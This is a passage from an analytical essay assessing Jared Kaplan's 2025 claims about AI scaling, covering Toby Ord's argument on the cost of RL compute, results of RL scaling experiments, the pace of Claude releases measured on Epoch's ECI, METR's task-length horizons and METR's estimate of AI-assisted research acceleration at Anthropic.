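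The RL line is therefore about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. If 100 times more test-time compute takes a model from 20% to 80%, RL compute has to rise 10,000-fold for the same gain. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, Ord treated this increase as equivalent to using about 1,000 times more test-time compute. Since matching a tenfold increase in test-time compute takes a hundredfold increase in RL compute, a gain the size of a GPT generation would take a million times more RL compute.

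On this account, scaling up RL had looked cheap only because labs started with so little of it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining cost. But once a lab spends as much on RL as on pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached equal spending on the two in July 2025.

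Ord concluded that the labs had perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase left. After that, more compute would improve models mainly by letting them think for longer, which the developer pays for with every answer, while it pays for training only once. He expected this to weaken one of the main forces behind AI progress and delay much more capable systems.

The last step of Ord's estimate is doubtful, so his figure of a million is not very reliable. Jones found that ten times more training replaced about fifteen times more search, so a hundred times more training would replace about 225 (15²) times more search, not 1,000. With 225, Ord's calculation gives about 50,000 times more RL compute, a twentieth of his figure. That is still far beyond any lab's budget, so his conclusion holds.

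Ord's underlying observation that most of the benefit of RL comes through longer answers fits the Claude results well. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 16% on AIME. Claude 3.7, with the same pretraining loss, scored 23% with reasoning turned off and 61% with it on. Better training added 7 points at a similar answer length, and thinking for longer added another 38.

### Curves that level off

Ord had to read slopes off charts with missing numbers. Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta and American universities, measured RL scaling directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on mathematics problems, tested them on problems they had held back, and fitted the share solved to this curve:

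R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute, R₀ is the share of problems the model solved at the start, and A is the ceiling that share approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For their best recipe, ScaleRL, B was about 2 in one set of runs. At that value, a ninefold increase in compute takes a model from 10% to 90% of its total gain. The 2020 pretraining law, by contrast, held over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

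This casts doubt on "clean log-linear scaling". The middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so someone who measured only the middle could easily miss the ceiling. ScaleRL's fitted ceiling was 61%, so the curves didn't flatten simply because scores can't exceed 100%.

But the ceiling depended on the setup. Allowing longer answers and using larger batches of problems both raised it. A larger model overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. At Y Combinator, Kaplan had named precision as one of the faults he would suspect if scaling seemed to fail, and in this case a precision fault had looked like a limit. The team also trained repeatedly on a fixed set of about 53,000 problems, whereas Kaplan expects developers to keep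 adding new and harder tasks.

Each of Jones's Hex runs also levelled off, and the straight line came from moving to larger networks. Language models may work the same way, with each run flattening while the best available run keeps improving log-linearly. Showing that would take well-tuned runs at many model sizes, and Khatri and colleagues tested only two.

Their forecasts were accurate, though over a short range. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run predicted the second half well, but this only doubled the compute. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that either a levelling-off curve or a log-linear one can approximate RL training, because the plateau usually appears only late. Their forecasts were reliable to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. Kaplan's claim that RL shows clean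 scaling laws, like pretraining, was therefore stronger than the published research supports.

### The replies to Ord

A reader commenting on Ord's essay objected that comparing slopes overlooks the purpose of RL. The reader argued that extra test-time compute helps a given model only up to a point, and that RL raises that point, so GPT-4 would not match GPT-5 however long it ran. Jones's data support this, since each Hex agent's strength also levelled off as its search grew. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive, but said his point was about the cost of that reasoning.

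Cheng and colleagues found mixed evidence that RL extends what a model can do. They let models try each problem up to 1,024 times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On most mathematics tests, RL improved the model's first attempt but reduced the number of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts, as if it had mostly learned to pick out reasoning it could already produce. On BoxNet, a planning task the original model almost always failed, RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. RL seems to add the most where the pretrained model rarely succeeds.

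Another reader questioned why the RL slope was shallow. Ord had pointed out that RL gives a model very little information per unit of compute, often a single right-or-wrong signal after thousands of tokens. The reader noted that a constant handicap would shift the line sideways without making it less steep. Longer answers during training could make it less steep. In DeepSeek's run, answer length grew roughly in step with the number of training steps, so total compute grew as the square of that number. This meant 100 times the compute allowed only 10 times the steps, which alone would halve the slope. Ord accepted that this might explain much of the effect. If it does, the shallow slope is partly an engineering problem, and developers could recover some of the loss by controlling answer length.

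A third reply was that RL can teach skills pretraining text doesn't contain, such as operating particular software. A developer might then sensibly spend most of its compute on RL even if RL is an inefficient way to raise a mathematics score. I think this reply is the most important for Kaplan's argument, because he told TechCrunch that using tools and learning from the results might matter more than reasoning.

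### Progress since October 2025

Ord told readers who replied that he expected AI progress to slow down, although this wasn't his main claim. So far it hasn't at Anthropic. By 机器之心's figures, Claude's AECI score rose about 16 points a year from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, then about 23 points a year to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026 and which scored 179.4. An unreleased model had reached 186.3 the same month. OpenAI's pace fell from about 24 points a year between GPT-4o and o3 to about 17 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4. That is still well above the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for models without reasoning.

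These scores count against a general slowdown, but they don't test Ord's arithmetic. Pretraining loss also fell in 2026, so RL can't account for all of the gains. Most of the year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, including RL, so Anthropic got these gains without the enormous RL runs that Ord thought unaffordable. Much of the improvement came from better methods, which Ord had explicitly left out of his estimate.

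Epoch AI found that the best ECI score from any lab had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread still active in November 2026, points out that only OpenAI sped up in 2024. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Many people credit that second speed-up to AI agents helping with the research. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have been getting the same gain from large-scale RL that OpenAI got a year earlier. If so, Kaplan was right in June 2025 that RL could still produce large gains, at least at his own company, and part of Anthropic's recent pace is a one-time gain that OpenAI has already had.

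## The pace of Claude releases and the length of tasks

Outsiders can't fully check Kaplan's claims about pretraining and RL because the companies keep most of the data private. But at Y Combinator in June 2025, he also made several claims that release dates and public tests can confirm or refute.

When the interviewer asked what Claude 4, then a few weeks old, would make possible over the next 12 months, Kaplan remarked in passing that Anthropic would be "in trouble" if a better model took that long. His advice to build products that would start working with a Claude 5 was a forecast, though he gave no date and named no product. He also forecast that Claude would improve steadily with each release, along "a kind of smooth curve" towards human-level AI. He repeated METR's finding that the length of tasks AI could do was doubling about every seven months, and added that over the next few years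 models might manage tasks that take people days, weeks or longer.

### The wait after Claude 4

The table gives the main Claude releases with their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). The ranges are 90% intervals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no range because Epoch uses it to fix the scale.

| Model | Release | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 126.5 (122.1–128.9) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 |
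| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 143.0 (140.9–144.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 144.4 (142.3–146.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 146.9 (145.2–148.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) |
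| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 (154.1–157.7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 (158.9–164.7) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | – |

Opus 4.1 came out 75 days after Opus 4. It scored only 1.4 points higher and the two intervals overlap, so a sceptic could refuse to count it as an improvement. Sonnet 4.5 came out 130 days after Opus 4, and its whole interval lies above Opus 4's. The wait for an improvement was therefore about eleven weeks if Opus 4.1 counts, and a little over four months if it doesn't.

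Twelve months was an easy target, because Anthropic had beaten its own best score about every four months since Claude 3 Opus. It went almost 15 months without a new Opus, since it never released Claude 3.5 Opus, but the cheaper Sonnet models outscored the old Opus in the meantime.

Fable 5, the first Claude 5 model, came out 383 days after Claude 4. It scored 19 points higher than Opus 4, a gap nearly as large as that between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. *Claude Fable*, Anthropic's product page, advertises the model for days-long tasks that earlier models could not sustain, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in that claim. Nobody has published a list of products that failed on Claude 4 and worked on Claude 5. Kaplan's advice was probably sound for many such products, but founders who followed it often would not have had to wait for Claude 5, because Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had already made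 most of the gain.

In his talk, Kaplan mentioned Fermat's Last Theorem as a problem on which a mathematician might spend a decade. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new fifth-generation model formalized the theorem's proof in 30 hours, meaning that it wrote the proof in a form a computer can check. Formalizing a known proof is much easier than finding one, but it is still a very large piece of work in this case.

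### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model it fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and α sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, since the two hours are the time a person would need.

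In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six models to judge from. A later update with more models put the doubling time for those released since 2024 at about 3.5 months. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while a 3.5-month doubling time multiplies it by about 11. Using METR's data, Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024. On either estimate, the pace Kaplan gave his audience was probably too slow by the time he cited it.

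Claude models' time horizons have since grown faster than a seven-month doubling would predict. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.9 hours in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the following February. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. Mythos Preview reached that length in April 2026, whereas a seven-month doubling from Opus 4.5 would have reached it in November.

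Sixteen hours is two working days, so models reached "days" less than a year after Kaplan's talk. But the horizon is the length of task that a model completes only half the time, and Kaplan told the same audience that some uses need 99.9%. If α is 1, for example, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at least 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than about ten minutes.

Nobody can yet say whether models have reached "weeks". Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts METR's longest task at 30 hours, less than one working week. METR described Mythos Preview as at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, and has since reported that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The estimates near the top are also fragile. Changing Opus 4.6's failures on the short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes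 steeper and crosses 50% earlier. Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 can work "for days at a time" doesn't settle the question, because it refers to how long the model runs, while METR measures how long a person would take to do the same task.

An audience member asked Kaplan why task length should grow exponentially when scaling laws predict only steady gains. Kaplan said he didn't know, but guessed that long tasks go wrong when a model doesn't notice a mistake it has made, so a small improvement in catching mistakes could double the length of task it can finish. The arithmetic works. A model with a 7% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour will finish about half of all ten-hour tasks. If it learns to catch half of those mistakes, it will finish about half of all twenty-hour tasks. Kaplan added that "those are just words" and that the measured trend was more interesting than the explanation.

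### The speed-up began before the reports of a wall

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score from any lab rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, so the pace picked up seven months before the press reported a scaling wall. By Epoch AI's current scores, GPT-4 had 126.2 points in March 2023 and the best model of April 2024 had 127.6, a gain of 1.4 points in 13 months. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of its first reasoning models, scores 136.6 and came out before The Information published its story about Orion.

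So the flattest stretch on this index was already over when the journalists wrote. They could hardly have known, since dating a break in a trend takes a year or two of later models. They were also writing about large pretraining runs, and models without reasoning training kept improving slowly.

The cause of the speedup is less certain than its date. OpenAI's first reasoning models came out five months after the break Epoch identified, and Epoch says only that the two roughly coincide. Some of the models that set the faster pace in mid-2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were not reasoning models.

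### A smooth curve with a step in it

In April 2026, one of Anthropic's two new models fit Kaplan's "smooth curve" much better than the other. Anthropic had drawn a straight line through the scores on its internal index (AECI) of eight of its frontier models, ending with Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above it, well within the usual scatter. Mythos Preview, which came out slightly earlier, scored about 5.8 points above it, a level the line would have reached roughly five months later.

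Mythos is a larger model than Opus, so part of the jump may have come from the increase in size. Todd warned at the time that it was a single data point, and that it might be explained by an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone are still consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But he argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because they show the pace itself rising.

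The step nearly disappears in the trend for the whole industry. Fable 5, which Anthropic calls a "Mythos-level model", has an ECI score of 162.5. That is within a point of Epoch AI's trend line for all labs, although the line is partly based on Fable 5's score.

For Claude alone, "smooth" is a fair description of progress over years but a poor one over months. A straight line from Claude 3 Opus to Fable 5 rises about 16 points a year, and no scored model in the table is more than five points from it. But scores rose less than 3 points in the five months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.1, then more than 10 in the next six. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough that some of this unevenness may be noise. Each new Opus scored higher than the last, as Kaplan had said it would, but he didn't forecast that the curve would get steeper.

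### AI help with research

The best evidence on why the trend got steeper comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

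METR guesses that AI help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the contributions simply add, then without that help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

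This fits awkwardly with Kaplan's account of progress at Y Combinator. He said AI was improving because researchers had found a simple way to make it better, by scaling up compute, and were "turning that crank", not because they had suddenly become smarter. If METR is right, the recent acceleration came mostly from something closer to extra researchers. Kaplan did expect many AI models to do scientific work together one day, but he presented this as a result of scaling and didn't suggest it would soon drive progress itself. Compute still matters, because AI models doing research need a lot of it to run.

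The 80% is a judgement, and readers can't check much of the evidence for it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times, which is a reason for caution. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The lower figure would also fit nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was partly catching up with gains OpenAI had already made from RL. I think some real speed-up is likely, but I am much less confident in a doubling caused mainly by AI.

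### Whether an index can show acceleration

All these comparisons of pace assume that a point on the index means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which critics of such indexes deny. ECI has no natural unit like the metre or the second. Epoch infers each model's ability from its benchmark scores, assuming that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve that differs between benchmarks only in position and steepness. A different assumption would change the spacing between models and could turn a straight trend line into a curved one.

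Many of the benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards also test mathematics, coding and long reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models, and they separate models more sharply than older tests do. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from testing reasoning models on what they do best. METR's time horizon may have a similar fault, because it joins a set of very short tasks to longer ones, and the trend steepens near the join. If so, both measures could be wrong about the acceleration even though they agree.

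Epoch AI checked for this by looking for the acceleration in four measures: ECI, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and WeirdML, a test built from unusual machine-learning problems. The acceleration appeared in the first three but not in WeirdML. This is a decent reply, but the exception weakens it, because WeirdML is the only one of the four that does not combine several sets of tasks, and a critic would therefore expect the acceleration to vanish there. However, WeirdML is only one narrow benchmark.

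The objection weakens any precise figure for the speed-up, such as 1.9 times or 90%, and equally weakens attempts to show a slowdown from the same indexes. It barely weakens Kaplan's remark about 12 months, which depends only on whether a later model was better, because benchmarks rank models much more reliably than they measure the size of the gap between them.

### The forecast of human-level AI

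The deadline for Kaplan's boldest forecast hasn't passed yet. In April 2025, the producers of Azeem Azhar's podcast summarised him as expecting human-level AI in two to three years, which means between spring 2027 and spring 2028. The title of his Perimeter Institute talk a week later gave a deadline of 2030.

Scoring Kaplan's prediction will require a definition, and he has used loose ones. At Y Combinator he spoke of human-level AI "broadly construed" and listed what AI still lacked, including the knowledge an employee builds up over years in an organisation, memory for long tasks, and judgement on tasks without a clear right answer. Further ahead, he pictured AI models doing the work of whole organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence),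 or "jagged AGI". A jagged system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so two fair judges of the same model in 2028 could disagree about whether Kaplan was right.
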